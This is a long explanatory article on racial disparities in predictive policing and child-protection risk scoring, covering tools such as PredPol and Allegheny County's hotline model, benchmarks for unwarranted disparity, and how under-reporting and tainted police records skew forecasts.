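# Racial disparities in predictive policing and child-protection risk scoring

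## How risk scores direct police patrols and child-protection investigations

Police forces and child-protection agencies in the United States use statistical models to help decide which streets officers patrol and which families investigators visit. The models use records of past cases to give places, people or families a risk score, which ranks them by how likely officials are to record a bad outcome for them. Police began this work in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, took up crime forecasting with federal officials. In 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, paid seven police agencies to develop models, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, began scoring calls to its child-abuse hotline in August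 2016. This was the first automated risk model to aid child-protection decisions, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026).

Critics of risk scores in policing and child protection object that the scores rely on records from agencies that already watched Black neighbourhoods and families more closely than others, and so send officials back to the same places and people. Supporters reply that officials have always ranked places and families, but did so using personal judgment that nobody could check.

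### Why agencies rank

In fiscal year 2024, US child-protection agencies received 4.365 million referrals, or reports of possible abuse or neglect. They screened in 47.1 percent, accepting them for an investigation or some alternative response, and screened out the rest. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026) quotes these federal figures. Other tallies for the year are lower. CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026) gives 4,087,496 referrals, and Child Trends' *State-level Data for Understanding Child Welfare in the United States* (2026) gives 3.8 million. On any of these counts, agencies looked into roughly half of the referrals.

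Police patrol hours are also limited. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Predictive Policing* (2026) attributes the appeal of forecasting to shrinking budgets and rising expectations, and police chiefs add that hiring is difficult. When capacity is fixed, a block gets a patrol car because its predicted risk is higher than that of other blocks, whatever the absolute level, so an error that raises some blocks' rankings takes patrols away from others. Child-protection agencies have slightly more flexibility because they can investigate more referrals if caseworkers take on more cases.

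Agencies also hoped to make better decisions. Before August 2016, Allegheny's screeners, the staff who take each referral and recommend whether to investigate, could look up a family's history in a county data warehouse, including records such as earlier foster placements or the adults' arrests. The county expected them to do this but gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found, and it could not confirm that they had looked. Screeners also did not learn what later happened to the families they had screened in or out, so they had little chance to improve. The county built its tool to make decisions more consistent and to use records that a screener might not have time to read, so that a dangerous history would be less likely to be missed.

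In the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the record of a workshop session, Temple University criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe noted that sergeants used to send extra officers wherever they thought crime was likely, with biases that no one could inspect. He therefore thinks predictive policing should be compared with those sergeants' decisions, not with an absence of policing. He and George Kikuchi of the Philadelphia police also tested an algorithm against gun-violence officers and police analysts at identifying the people in a district most likely to do serious harm. The algorithm was significantly more accurate, but that result does not show whether it named people from some groups too often.

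### From a crime record to a patrol car

Police use place-based prediction, which forecasts where crime will be recorded, to direct patrols. The best-known product was PredPol, whose makers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. The idea is that some crimes make others more likely nearby and soon after. A burglary, for example, raises the chance of another because the same people return or because the weakness they exploited is still there. Ratcliffe found a similar pattern in Philadelphia, where a second shooting within 400 feet was 33 percent more likely than expected in the two weeks after the first.

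A reported incident is a crime that a member of the public tells the police about, as when a householder comes home to a broken window and phones them. The department logs the type of crime, the time and the address. A discovered incident is one that an officer observes, as when a patrol stops a man on a corner and finds drugs in his pocket. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, told the workshop that the earthquake-inspired tool used calls and crime reports but not arrests. Other departments have used arrests in their models, and the choice of data changes where the models predict crime. None of these models' data include crimes that nobody reports and no officer sees.

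Developers train a model to predict a recorded outcome, called the label. Here the label is a new burglary report from a particular area of the city. The software divides the map into boxes 500 feet on a side and gives each a score, which is its estimated risk based on the crimes recorded in and around it. A department can cover only a limited number of boxes, so the cut-off depends on its capacity, and it selects the boxes with the highest scores. Officers then receive a map with advice to patrol the marked boxes or park a car there.

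Officers decide what to do when they reach a forecast area. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, calls this the "handoff problem" in the National Academies' *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025). Her example is an officer who has seen several forecasts for one area and starts going there on days when the software has not picked it, which is neither old-fashioned police work nor what the designers intended. If the officer stops someone or makes an arrest, that creates a new record. If the department's model uses such records, they help determine its next forecasts, a cycle researchers call a feedback loop.

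Some place-based tools use more than past crime data. One early patrol-management product added the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. Risk terrain modeling maps physical features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can mark a spot as risky before anyone has recorded a crime there. It may also help identify a remedy other than patrol, such as better lighting.

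Person-based prediction scores or lists individuals by their predicted chance of offending or of becoming a victim. One example is Operation LASER in Los Angeles, which the sociologist Sarah Brayne studied from inside the department and describes in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). Police gave a person five points each for a violent crime on record, a documented gang affiliation, an earlier handgun arrest, and being on parole or probation. The resulting list held too many people to be useful, so the department added one point for every police contact, regardless of what officers found. Officers got bulletins telling them to find, stop and interview the people with the highest scores. A man on parole with an old handgun arrest would start with ten points. After six stops he would have sixteen and rank above someone with three of the four original markers and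 no recent stops.

The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List used records of who had been arrested together to rank 426 people. The model estimated that they were about 500 times as likely as the average resident to be homicide victims. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office listed about 1,000 "prolific offenders" and sent deputies to question them. These programmes got most of the press coverage, but person-based prediction is much rarer than place-based prediction. John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND doubts that the Pasco scheme and a similar one in Los Angeles count as prediction, because they combined a points total with officers' judgement.

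Few departments now buy forecasting as a separate product. The R Street Institute describes it as part of larger police software packages, sold under names such as "data fusion". SoundThinking has taken over the clients of PredPol's successor, Geolitica. Person-based prediction also continues. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Predictive policing stories* reported a 404 Media finding that Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who pull drivers over without suspecting them of any specific crime.

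### From a hotline call to a home visit

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh calls about a boy who keeps arriving at school hungry and unwashed. State staff first classify the call. Because it alleges neglect, the county may choose whether to investigate. If it alleged abuse as Pennsylvania's statute defines it, the county would have to investigate regardless of any model's prediction. Discretionary referrals like the teacher's made up 85 percent of those that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied.

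The screener reads the allegation and the family's history and then runs the tool. Its developers built the model from the county's earlier cases and chose removal as the outcome to predict. For each child in the household, the model estimates the chance that a court will order that child out of the home within two years if the county investigates. The inputs include earlier referrals and court, jail and birth records, for the adults as well as the children. The screener sees one score from 1 to 20, the highest among the children.

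Cut-offs apply at both ends of the scale. When a score exceeds 17 and there is a child of 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice instead of the number, investigation becomes the default, and a supervisor must approve any decision to screen out. A score below 11 with no child under 12 produces a recommendation to close the referral, which staff can disregard without special approval. The county has changed these thresholds over the years. For all other referrals, the screener weighs the score along with the other information and makes a recommendation to a supervisor. Between 2010 and September 2019, the county screened in 44 percent of its discretionary referrals.

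An investigator, who does not see the score, then visits the home and talks to people who know the family. By law, the investigation can take up to 60 days. The county may then close the matter, open a case for monitoring and services, or ask a court to approve a removal. In 9.2 percent of screened-in referrals, at least one child left home within three months. The episode also goes into the family's file. If someone else calls about the same boy a year later, the model's inputs will include the teacher's call, even if the first investigator found nothing wrong.

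The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome a model predicts. Child Trends puts the national base rate for an agency finding of maltreatment at 16 percent of investigated children. The rate is lower for removal from the home, the outcome used in Allegheny, so two models of the same families can give quite different pictures of how common danger is. Neither outcome is the same as harm to a child. *Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 survey by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues for the American Civil Liberties Union, compares removal to arrest because each depends on an official's decision and can happen to someone who did nothing wrong.

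Allegheny's developers left race out of the inputs, but other inputs can act as proxy variables for it. In a segregated city, for instance, an address is a good indicator of a resident's race. Rashida Richardson, a law professor at Northeastern University, makes this her main objection to the claim that place-based policing tools are neutral. She argues that after generations of segregation, most American data about places are partly data about race.

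Hotline screening decides whether a family is investigated at all. The other main use of risk scores in child protection is in cases that are already open. Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool from the company Eckerd Connects, flags open cases for priority review. In Florida it selected children under four in households with an earlier investigation and a current allegation involving both substance misuse and family violence. Errors have different consequences here than in hotline screening. Because the family already has a caseworker, a false alarm brings closer scrutiny of people the agency is already watching, while a miss means that a reviewer passes over a child the agency already knew about. Illinois dropped the Eckerd tool in 2017 because it did not seem to predict much, and four more states followed. Samant and colleagues found that agencies in at least 11 states were using some kind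 of predictive tool, and that agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered doing so.

### Unequal contact before the scores

Racial gaps in official contact predate this software. A disparity is any difference between groups in how often officials stop people, investigate them or separate families. It does not by itself show unfair treatment, but it does show what kind of records a model starts from.

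*Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022* (Tapp and Davis, 2024) reports a national Justice Department survey of residents aged 16 and over. Police had initiated contact with 8.2 percent of White residents in the previous year, 7.1 percent of Black residents and 7.2 percent of Hispanic residents. Black residents fared worse than White residents during encounters. Officers ticketed 46 percent of the Black drivers they stopped and 39 percent of the White drivers. Among people with any police contact, 3.7 percent of Black residents and 1.4 percent of White residents experienced force or the threat of it. According to NCJA's account of the 2022 data, police searched or arrested 8 percent of Black people and 6 percent of White people in street stops.

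The survey, however, is only a rough measure of patrols. These percentages count each person once, so a man whom officers stopped ten times counts the same as a man they stopped once. The sample also excludes people in jail or prison. A national average hides differences between neighbourhoods, and place-based prediction works at the neighbourhood level.

Racial disparities in child protection appear from the first contact. Black children are 88 percent more likely than White children to undergo an investigation and more than twice as likely to enter foster care by 18, according to research from 2017 and 2014 cited by Rittenhouse and colleagues. *Cumulative Risks of Child Welfare System Involvement in the United States, 2016-2023* (2026), led by the sociologist Youngmin Yi, used investigation rates at each age to calculate the risk over a whole childhood, which was 32.2 percent for all US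 children. The Rutgers School of Criminal Justice's *Before the COVID-19 Pandemic, Children's Likelihood of Coming in Contact* (2026) notes that risks had fallen since 2016, though unequally across racial groups. In 2023 they were still highest for Native American and Black children. Local risks can be far higher. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed Child Welfare Investigation Data* cites an estimate that 63 percent of Black children in Maricopa County, Arizona, will go through an investigation before they turn 18. It adds that, by some estimates, a Black youth is far more likely to face a child-protection investigation than a police stop.

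The gap persists among confirmed cases. Black children were 22.7 percent of the victims that agencies identified in 2024, by CWLA's count, but about 14 percent of all children. White children were 40.8 percent of victims and 46 percent of all children. A Black child was therefore about 1.8 times as likely as a White child to be recorded as a victim.

Much of the racial disparity in child-protection investigations is present before a screener receives a referral. Allegheny County's population is 13.5 percent Black, yet about half of its referrals involve a Black child. Professionals made over 70 percent of the referrals that agencies screened in during 2023, and police and school staff made more than half of those, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*. Families who have more contact with police therefore have more chances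 of being referred to child protection.

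## When unequal scrutiny is unwarranted

Black families could face more investigations because their children are in more danger, because callers and officials judge them more harshly, or both. Officials over-surveil a group only when they patrol, stop or investigate its members more often than members of another group with the same true risk. For a hotline screener, that risk is the chance that a child will be harmed if the agency does nothing, and for a police officer, it is the chance that the person is committing a crime.

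The definition compares groups, so an agency that investigated far too many families of every race would be intrusive but would not over-surveil any one group in this sense.

### Three measures of one gap

Suppose a county hotline receives calls about 1,000 Black families and 1,000 White families, and 200 of the Black families and 300 of the White families have a child who will come to harm without help. A model gives each family a high or low score, mostly by counting earlier calls. People in this county report Black families for things they would overlook in White families, so Black families have more earlier calls on record. As a result, the model gives high scores to 80 percent of the endangered Black families and 60 percent of the endangered White families. Among safe families, it gives high scores to 40 percent of the Black families and 20 percent of the White families. Screeners investigate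 every family with a high score and close the case of every family with a low one.

| Families compared | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | 480 of 1,000 | 320 of 1,000 | 16 points |
| High score | 480 of 480 | 320 of 320 | 0 |
| Low score | 0 of 520 | 0 of 680 | 0 |
| Child in danger | 160 of 200 | 180 of 300 | 20 points |
| Child safe | 320 of 800 | 140 of 700 | 20 points |

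The raw gap is 16 points, but the unwarranted disparity is the 20-point gap among families with the same true risk. Among families with a safe child, Black families are twice as likely as White families to get a visit. This disparity began with the callers, and the screeners preserved it because they treated equal scores equally when the scores themselves were skewed.

Here the raw gap is smaller than the unwarranted gap because White families were more often in danger and so should have had more visits. If the two danger rates were swapped, the raw gap would be 24 points and the unwarranted gap would still be 20. The measures also differ in real data. For Allegheny County before it adopted its tool, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated a raw screening gap of 10.9 points. They estimated a gap of 6.4 points among cases with the same score and similar details, and between 8.8 and 10.5 points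 among cases with the same potential for future maltreatment.

*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) makes the second kind of comparison in policing. It covers 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York, in which officers frisked 44 percent of the White people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. Officers are allowed to frisk someone they believe has a weapon, so the paper compares people with a similar estimated risk of carrying one. This is fairer than comparing everyone, but if the estimates are skewed, the comparison will miss some of the disparity, as it did in the invented county.

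### Choosing a benchmark

In a real county, nobody knows the true risk, so critics and defenders of an agency compare its scrutiny of each racial group with the group's share of a population they can count. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) lists the populations usually used for police stops: residents, licensed drivers, arrestees and the suspects in crime reports.

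The Center for Constitutional Rights, which brought the lawsuit *Floyd v. City of New York* over stop-and-frisk, compared each group's share of police stops with its share of the population. About 85 percent of the people stopped were Black or Latino, compared with 52 percent of the city's residents. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025) uses a similar benchmark for London, taking the search rate for the whole population as the expected rate for every group.

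Population share has the advantage that police do not produce the data, but it assumes that every group would warrant the same rate of stops. It also does not settle whether to express the gap as a difference or a ratio. According to the court-appointed NYPD Monitor's *Twentieth Report* (2024), New York police made 55.5 stops per 1,000 Black residents in 2013 and 7.7 per 1,000 White and other residents. By 2022 the rates were 5.5 and 0.4. The difference fell by almost 90 percent, while the ratio roughly doubled, from 7 to 14.

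New York City preferred to judge its police stops against recorded crime. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Mayor Michael Bloomberg's administration said it was concentrating stops in high-crime areas, but the researcher Jeffrey Fagan found that racial gaps remained after he controlled for the crime rate. In 2013 a court held the city liable, partly for indirect racial profiling based on descriptions in criminal complaints, Prison Legal News reports. Even an accurate description such as "young Black man" fits thousands of people who had no part in the crime.

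Records can also contain the bias researchers are looking for. The psychologist Joseph Cesario has defended crime-based benchmarks in studies of police shootings. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) objects that if courts jail Black people more readily for the same crimes, figures based on convicted people will exaggerate racial differences in offending. Police treatment will then look more proportionate than it is.

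Others base their argument on the benefits of scrutiny. According to the law professor Tracey Meares, defenders of the New York stops said that the policy kept crime low, mostly benefiting the people who complained about it. In child protection, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) distinguishes a child's level of risk from the benefit of one more investigation. In their randomised trial of 4,681 cases, teams of caseworkers could consult a risk score only for a randomly chosen group of the reported families. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 percent with no increase in investigations, either overall or of the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills think the caseworkers were looking for families a visit could help.

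True risk is the best benchmark for over-surveillance, because comparing contact rates with it shows whether the official reason for contact explains who is contacted. Whether people benefit from the contact matters more for deciding which group the disparity harms.

### Estimating true risk in Michigan

Once officials place a child in foster care, nobody can observe whether the child would have been safe at home. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, addressed this problem by using Michigan's system for assigning staff. The state hotline sends each call to the available screener who has waited longest, and local offices then mostly assign investigators in rotation. Families are therefore matched with officials almost at random, and over time the screeners on a given shift receive similar mixtures of families.

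If one of those screeners closed every call, no child in her caseload would go into foster care, and the share who later suffered maltreatment would give the true risk for every screener's caseload. No screener does this, but many come close to zero placements, since only 2 percent of calls end in placement. The economists plotted the later maltreatment rate against the placement rate for 162 screeners and extended the line to zero placements. They did this separately by race, then repeated it with 814 investigators.

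They counted a new investigation within six months as maltreatment. By that measure, the risk was 12.9 percent for Black children and 14.1 percent for White children. The rest is subtraction. Taking the endangered children whom officials left at home away from the estimated total gives the number of endangered children whom officials removed. With a share *p* of children at risk, the overall measure is:

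Unwarranted disparity = (1 − *p*) × gap among safe children + *p* × gap among endangered children

Screeners sent calls about Black children to investigation 5 percentage points more often than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Investigators then placed Black children in foster care 1.7 percentage points more often than White children with the same potential. Over both stages, calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care, a gap of 1.1 percentage points compared with an average placement rate of 2 percent. Screeners accounted for 13 to 19 percent of that gap, depending on which stage the calculation takes first. Their share is small because few investigations end in foster care.

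Officials placed 8.5 percent of endangered Black children and 4.5 percent of endangered White children, while the gap among safe children was about half a percentage point. Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that agencies may be leaving White children in dangerous homes. White investigators, who are the majority in Michigan, placed endangered Black children 8.4 percentage points more often than endangered White children, while Black investigators placed them 5.7 points less often.

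The study's main weakness is that it measures maltreatment by new investigations, which happen only when somebody calls and a screener accepts the call. The economists themselves found that screeners accept calls about Black children more readily. They argue that this inflates Black children's apparent risk and so makes the study's estimate of the disparity too low. They got similar results when they counted only confirmed maltreatment or later foster care. But biased calls would also put some safe Black children in the "endangered" group, which weakens the suggestion that removal was protecting the Black children in that group.

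### Poverty or bias

Brett Drake of Washington University in St. Louis attributes most of the racial gap in child protection to poverty and exposure to harm. In *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement*, Drake, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared the gap in reports with gaps in hardships that child-protection staff do not record. Black children were reported at less than twice the rate of White children. For child poverty, single-parent families, teenage births and adults without a high school degree, the Black–White ratio ranged from 2 to about 3. The ratios for infant mortality and homicide injuries were also larger than the ratio for reports, while the ratio for accidental deaths was similar. Drake and his co-authors reason that if callers were reporting Black families more than the danger warranted, the ratio for reports should be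 unusually high compared with the others.

This reasoning depends on how strongly those hardships are correlated with maltreatment. There is evidence that poverty helps cause maltreatment, but many poor parents do not neglect their children. Infant mortality figures also would not show whether a doctor had wrongly suspected a Black father of abuse. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse when the child was Black and more likely to miss it when the child was White.

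Drake and colleagues also found that in 2017 a reported Black child's odds of placement were 0.78 times a reported White child's, after adjustment for age, sex, type of allegation, type of reporter and the county income of households of the same race. Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023), in *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, likewise found that investigators remove Black and White children at similar rates, and that Black children are over-represented in foster care mainly because they are investigated more often. The advocacy group NCCPR (2023), under the heading "B.S. in, B.S. out", dismissed Drake's claim about decisions after a report.

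Part of the conflict with the Michigan result comes from adjusting for income. Suppose investigators remove poor children more readily than better-off children in equal danger. Black families are more likely to be poor, so their children are removed more often. Adjusting for income attributes this difference to poverty, and the racial gap shrinks or disappears, whereas comparing children at equal risk counts the difference as unwarranted. The equal-risk comparison already accounts for any danger that poverty creates, because it matches children on how much danger they are in.

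The Michigan economists also tested whether investigators were using race as a rough guide to danger. Investigators who did so accurately would place more White children, whose risk was slightly higher. The economists' model of these decisions instead suggests racial preferences or mistaken beliefs.

In *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (2024), Baron, Doyle and colleagues extended the approach to 23 million investigations in 45 states. They could not identify individual caseworkers, so they calculated the gap under a range of assumptions about what would have happened to the removed children if they had stayed home. The estimates ranged from 0.17 to 1.66 points. The central estimate was 1.22, 42 percent larger than the usual adjustments gave. The gap fell from 1.9 points in 2008 to 0.76 in 2020, as agencies removed fewer Black children. In eight states, the gap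 was reversed.

Drake's team used the same federal data but counted children as Black only if the records listed no other race and no Hispanic ethnicity. They also adjusted for differences between counties, whereas the national estimate includes the effect of Black families living where agencies remove more children. These choices may explain some of the disagreement.

The Center for the Study of Social Policy's *Systemically Neglected* (2025) treats poverty and bias as parts of one problem. It argues that racism elsewhere in society compounds racism within child-protection agencies, whose vague definitions of maltreatment leave room for prejudice. Researchers at McGill University matched 55,458 otherwise similar cases and found that agencies placed Black children outside the home at twice the rate of White children. They concluded that poverty alone could not explain the difference, although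 matching cannot remove differences that caseworkers never recorded.

The Michigan evidence is stronger than Drake's on decisions made after a call, because it compares children by what later happened to them. It cannot settle whether people report Black families too often in the first place. Drake's evidence addresses that question, but only through indirect signs of maltreatment.

### Too many stops and too little help

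Residents of a neighbourhood may complain that officers stop their sons for no reason and also take forty minutes to arrive after a break-in. The department might reply that it spends as many officer-hours there as in other places with the same crime rate. Both complaints could still be true, because officers could be spending those hours stopping people they should leave alone while responding slowly to people who need them.

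An overall measure of unwarranted disparity can hide both over-surveillance and under-protection, because the two can cancel out. Suppose 20 percent of the families reported to a hotline have a child in danger. Screeners investigate safe Black families 5 percentage points more often than safe White families, and endangered Black families 20 percentage points less often than endangered White families. The average disparity is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, even though the agency is over-surveilling Black families and under-protecting their children. Only separate figures for safe and endangered families would reveal this.

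Police also make many stops in response to calls for help. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) reports that New York police recorded 34,009 stops from 2018 to 2020, and that 62 percent of them followed a 911 call. A resident may resent a stop that police made in response to another resident's call. But only about one call in 900 led to a stop, so a department could make far fewer stops and still answer nearly all its calls as before.

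### When an investigation helps

Suppose an investigator finds an exhausted mother and a broken heater, and arranges a repair and a childcare place. If most investigations went like this, Black families would benefit from being investigated more often, and White families would have grounds to complain. The disparity between families at equal risk would be the same size, but it would harm White families instead.

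In Michigan, investigators opened a case and recommended services, without removing the child, in 6.8 percent of investigations. Of the families offered one parenting programme, 5 to 10 percent accepted and only 1 to 2 percent finished. Baron and colleagues found no clear effect of investigation itself on later maltreatment, though their estimate was imprecise.

The case that children benefit is stronger for removal. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved schooling and reduced later crime among children whose placement depended on which investigator they got. Using those results, Baron and colleagues calculate that lowering the placement rate of investigated Black children to match that of White children at equal risk could widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10 percent. This rough estimate leaves out what parents and children lose by separation.

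However, an agency can provide useful services without an investigation. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, the agency offers voluntary help to some families after screening out their referrals. The mother with the broken heater could get it repaired that way, without an official inspecting her home and adding an investigation to her file.

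## Why police records misstate crime

Comparing patrols with true risk requires knowing how much crime each neighbourhood has, and police records do not show this. A crime enters the records only if someone reports it or an officer discovers it. For any area, then:

Recorded crime = true crime × chance of recording

Suppose Eastgate and Westgate each have 10,000 residents and 1,000 offences a year. The police record 30 percent of offences in Eastgate and 10 percent in Westgate, which gives 300 records from Eastgate and 100 from Westgate. A model trained on those records will predict three times as much crime in Eastgate. If the department divides patrol hours in the same proportion, Eastgate gets three-quarters of them. Westgate could have twice as much crime as Eastgate and still rank lower, because 2,000 offences there would produce only 200 records.

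Unrecorded crimes do not distort the ranking if the same share goes unrecorded in every area. If two areas each had 1,000 crimes and each crime had a 10 percent chance of being recorded, each area would have 100 records and the model would correctly rate them as equal.

*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) explains that for a crime to be recorded, someone has to tell the police and the police have to enter it in their database. If Eastgate's residents report 60 percent of offences and officers log half of those reports, 30 percent of offences are recorded. The paper cites research from Kensington, where crimes went unrecorded both because police tended to reject complaints from White working-class residents and because people in racially mixed areas were less willing to complain.

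The chance that a crime is reported also changes over time. Residents of Milwaukee, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crimes after broadcasts about police violence against an unarmed Black man. A model would register that as a fall in crime. Charlotte Gill, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the National Academies workshop that people may also report more once they work with the police, which can make a successful programme look like a failure. For this reason, *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a model of crime policy in Bolivia, counts simulated crimes and reports separately.

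### Offences that people report and offences that officers find

Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist and co-founder of PredPol, suggests in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* that most records of property crime come from calls by the public and that officers discover most drug offences, though he found no precise figures.

Drug records depend heavily on where officers look, because buyers and sellers both want the sale to go ahead and neither will call the police. Federal household surveys have long found broadly similar rates of illegal drug use among Black and White Americans, yet police arrest Black Americans for drug offences far more often. The comparison is imperfect because the surveys ask about use, while some of the arrests are for selling. Sales on a street corner are also easier to spot than sales in a living room, and a model trained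 on arrests would treat that difference in detection as a difference in crime. Drug arrests are an example of selective labels, outcomes that exist only for the people whom officials chose to search. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* describes a simulation of Oakland by Kristian Lum and William Isaac in which forecasts built on drug records would have sent officers back to the communities they were already over-policing.

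Homicide counts are probably the police data that come closest to the true amount of crime, because a killing usually leaves a body and police open a file no matter how many officers were patrolling nearby. But killings are too rare to support a daily forecast for a box 500 feet wide.

Police hear about some crimes much more often than others. In the 2018 federal victimisation survey, victims said that police had heard about 63 percent of robberies, 61 percent of aggravated assaults, 38 percent of simple assaults and 25 percent of rapes and sexual assaults (quoted in Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021, *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*). At those rates, if two neighbourhoods had the same amount of violence, the one where most of it was sexual would look much safer in police records than the one where most of it was robbery.

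*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), on an experiment in Pittsburgh, treats serious violent crime as a safer basis for forecasts than drug arrests, because reports of violence depend less on whether officers are around. Using violent crime data addresses the distortion caused by where officers patrol, but not the distortion caused by victims not reporting crimes.

Brantingham cites federal figures in which White victims fail to report crimes more often than Black or Hispanic victims. Akpinar and her co-authors cite a study in which victims reported 44 percent of assaults where both people were Black, and 25 to 33 percent for other racial pairings. These findings are unexpected because people who think badly of their local police report less, which suggests that crimes in Black neighbourhoods would be more underreported. If neighbourhoods followed the pattern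 in these figures, a model using only victims' reports would overstate assaults in Black areas relative to White ones, even if no officer had done anything wrong.

### A forecast built on victims' reports

PredPol responded to the Oakland simulation by saying that its software used no arrests, drug offences or traffic citations. Akpinar and colleagues tested whether excluding those records is enough to prevent bias. They studied Bogotá because they needed reporting rates for individual parts of a city, which the American survey does not publish. Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across the city's 19 urban districts. Depending on the district, 5 to 18 percent of residents had been victims of a crime in the first half of 2014, and 13 to 33 percent of victims had reported it.

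The researchers simulated six years of crime to match each district's victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random until each district matched its reporting rate. They fitted an earthquake-style model, similar to PredPol's, to about four years of the data. For each of the next 189 days, they used it to select the 50 grid squares with the highest predicted crime. Each square was a kilometre across, and together the 50 covered about 5.7 percent of the city. They repeated the procedure 50 times and compared the results with those of a model fitted to every simulated crime, reported or not.

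The model given data on every crime selected about the right number of squares in each district. The model given only reported crimes selected 20 percent of the correct number in Usaquén, where few victims report crimes, and 126 percent in Kennedy, where more do. In Kennedy, that was 3.3 squares too many on an average day.

| District | Residents victimised | Victims who reported | Lowest true crime rate that drew a patrol |
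|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 14% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 0.27 |

The last column gives the average minimum number of expected crimes per day at which the model picked a square. The simulation scaled the population down, so only the comparison between districts is meaningful. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be picked, which is an unwarranted disparity between places. With the full data, the minimum was about 0.5 in all the districts that regularly had hot spots.

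A simpler model that averaged each square's recent crime counts made much the same errors. Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate made the number of squares picked in each district nearly correct, but they were often the wrong squares. Suppose a district has a 20 percent reporting rate and two squares with ten crimes each, and victims happen to report three crimes in one square and one in the other. Dividing by 0.2 gives 15 and 5, which add up to the correct total of 20 but are wrong for both squares. Correcting this would require a separate survey for every square, and surveys usually record where people live, while many crimes happen to people away from home.

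The simulation shows that removing arrests from the data does not make a forecast neutral. The survey had no data on race, and the errors did not follow wealth, so the simulation does not show that victims' reports lead to racial disparities. Usaquén, one of Bogotá's richest districts, has a low reporting rate, which the researchers suspect is partly because so much of its crime is burglary and theft. The simulation also left out any effect of patrols on crime or reporting. In an American city, the direction of the error would depend on which neighbourhoods' residents call the police, and no published survey measures that street by street.

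### Records from unlawful policing

Police can also distort crime records deliberately. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes two ways this happened in New York during the same period. Under pressure to show that serious crime was falling, some precinct commanders went to crime scenes and talked victims out of filing complaints. Some officers also planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. As a result, the records understated serious crime and overstated petty crime, and the false arrests could not be told apart from other arrests in the data.

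In Los Angeles, the police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The error became known in 2015, after the department had begun working with PredPol. Nobody has shown whether the software used those records.

Richardson and colleagues found 13 places where a police force had developed or used prediction tools while under a government investigation or court-supervised settlement over corrupt, biased or illegal policing. The places included Baltimore, Ferguson, New York and Seattle. In nine of the 13, records from the period of misconduct were available to the prediction system. The evidence on the other four was inconclusive.

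The three researchers acknowledge that the availability of tainted records to a forecasting system is weak evidence that they affected its forecasts. Police and vendors disclosed so little that the researchers could rarely trace a tainted record into a forecast, let alone measure its effect. Their clearest case is Chicago, where they found strong evidence that the system used records from a period when, according to an ACLU study, officers made many unlawful stops, disproportionately of Black residents. They thought it extremely likely that the New Orleans system also used tainted records, but secrecy prevented a proper assessment in Maricopa County, Arizona.

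After a policing scandal, a settlement requires officers to stop making unlawful arrests, but it seldom specifies what the department should do with the records of arrests they already made. New models can be trained on those records for years.

Enforcement can be unequal without being unlawful, and crime forecasts are one way to look for unequal enforcement. In 2022, University of Chicago researchers built a model that predicted violent and property crime a week ahead in squares about 1,000 feet across. They left out drug crimes, and they modelled arrests separately. When they raised the crime rate in the model by 10 percent, modelled arrests rose in wealthier neighbourhoods and fell in poorer ones.

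The researchers looked for the same thing in Chicago's actual records for 2014 to 2017. Between February and the summer, crime rose by roughly similar percentages in rich and poor areas, but arrests per crime rose in the rich areas and fell elsewhere. The researchers had no arrest data for other large cities, but the model predicted that a rise in crime there would lead to fewer recorded crimes in poorer areas a week later, perhaps because police had gone to other areas and were recording less.

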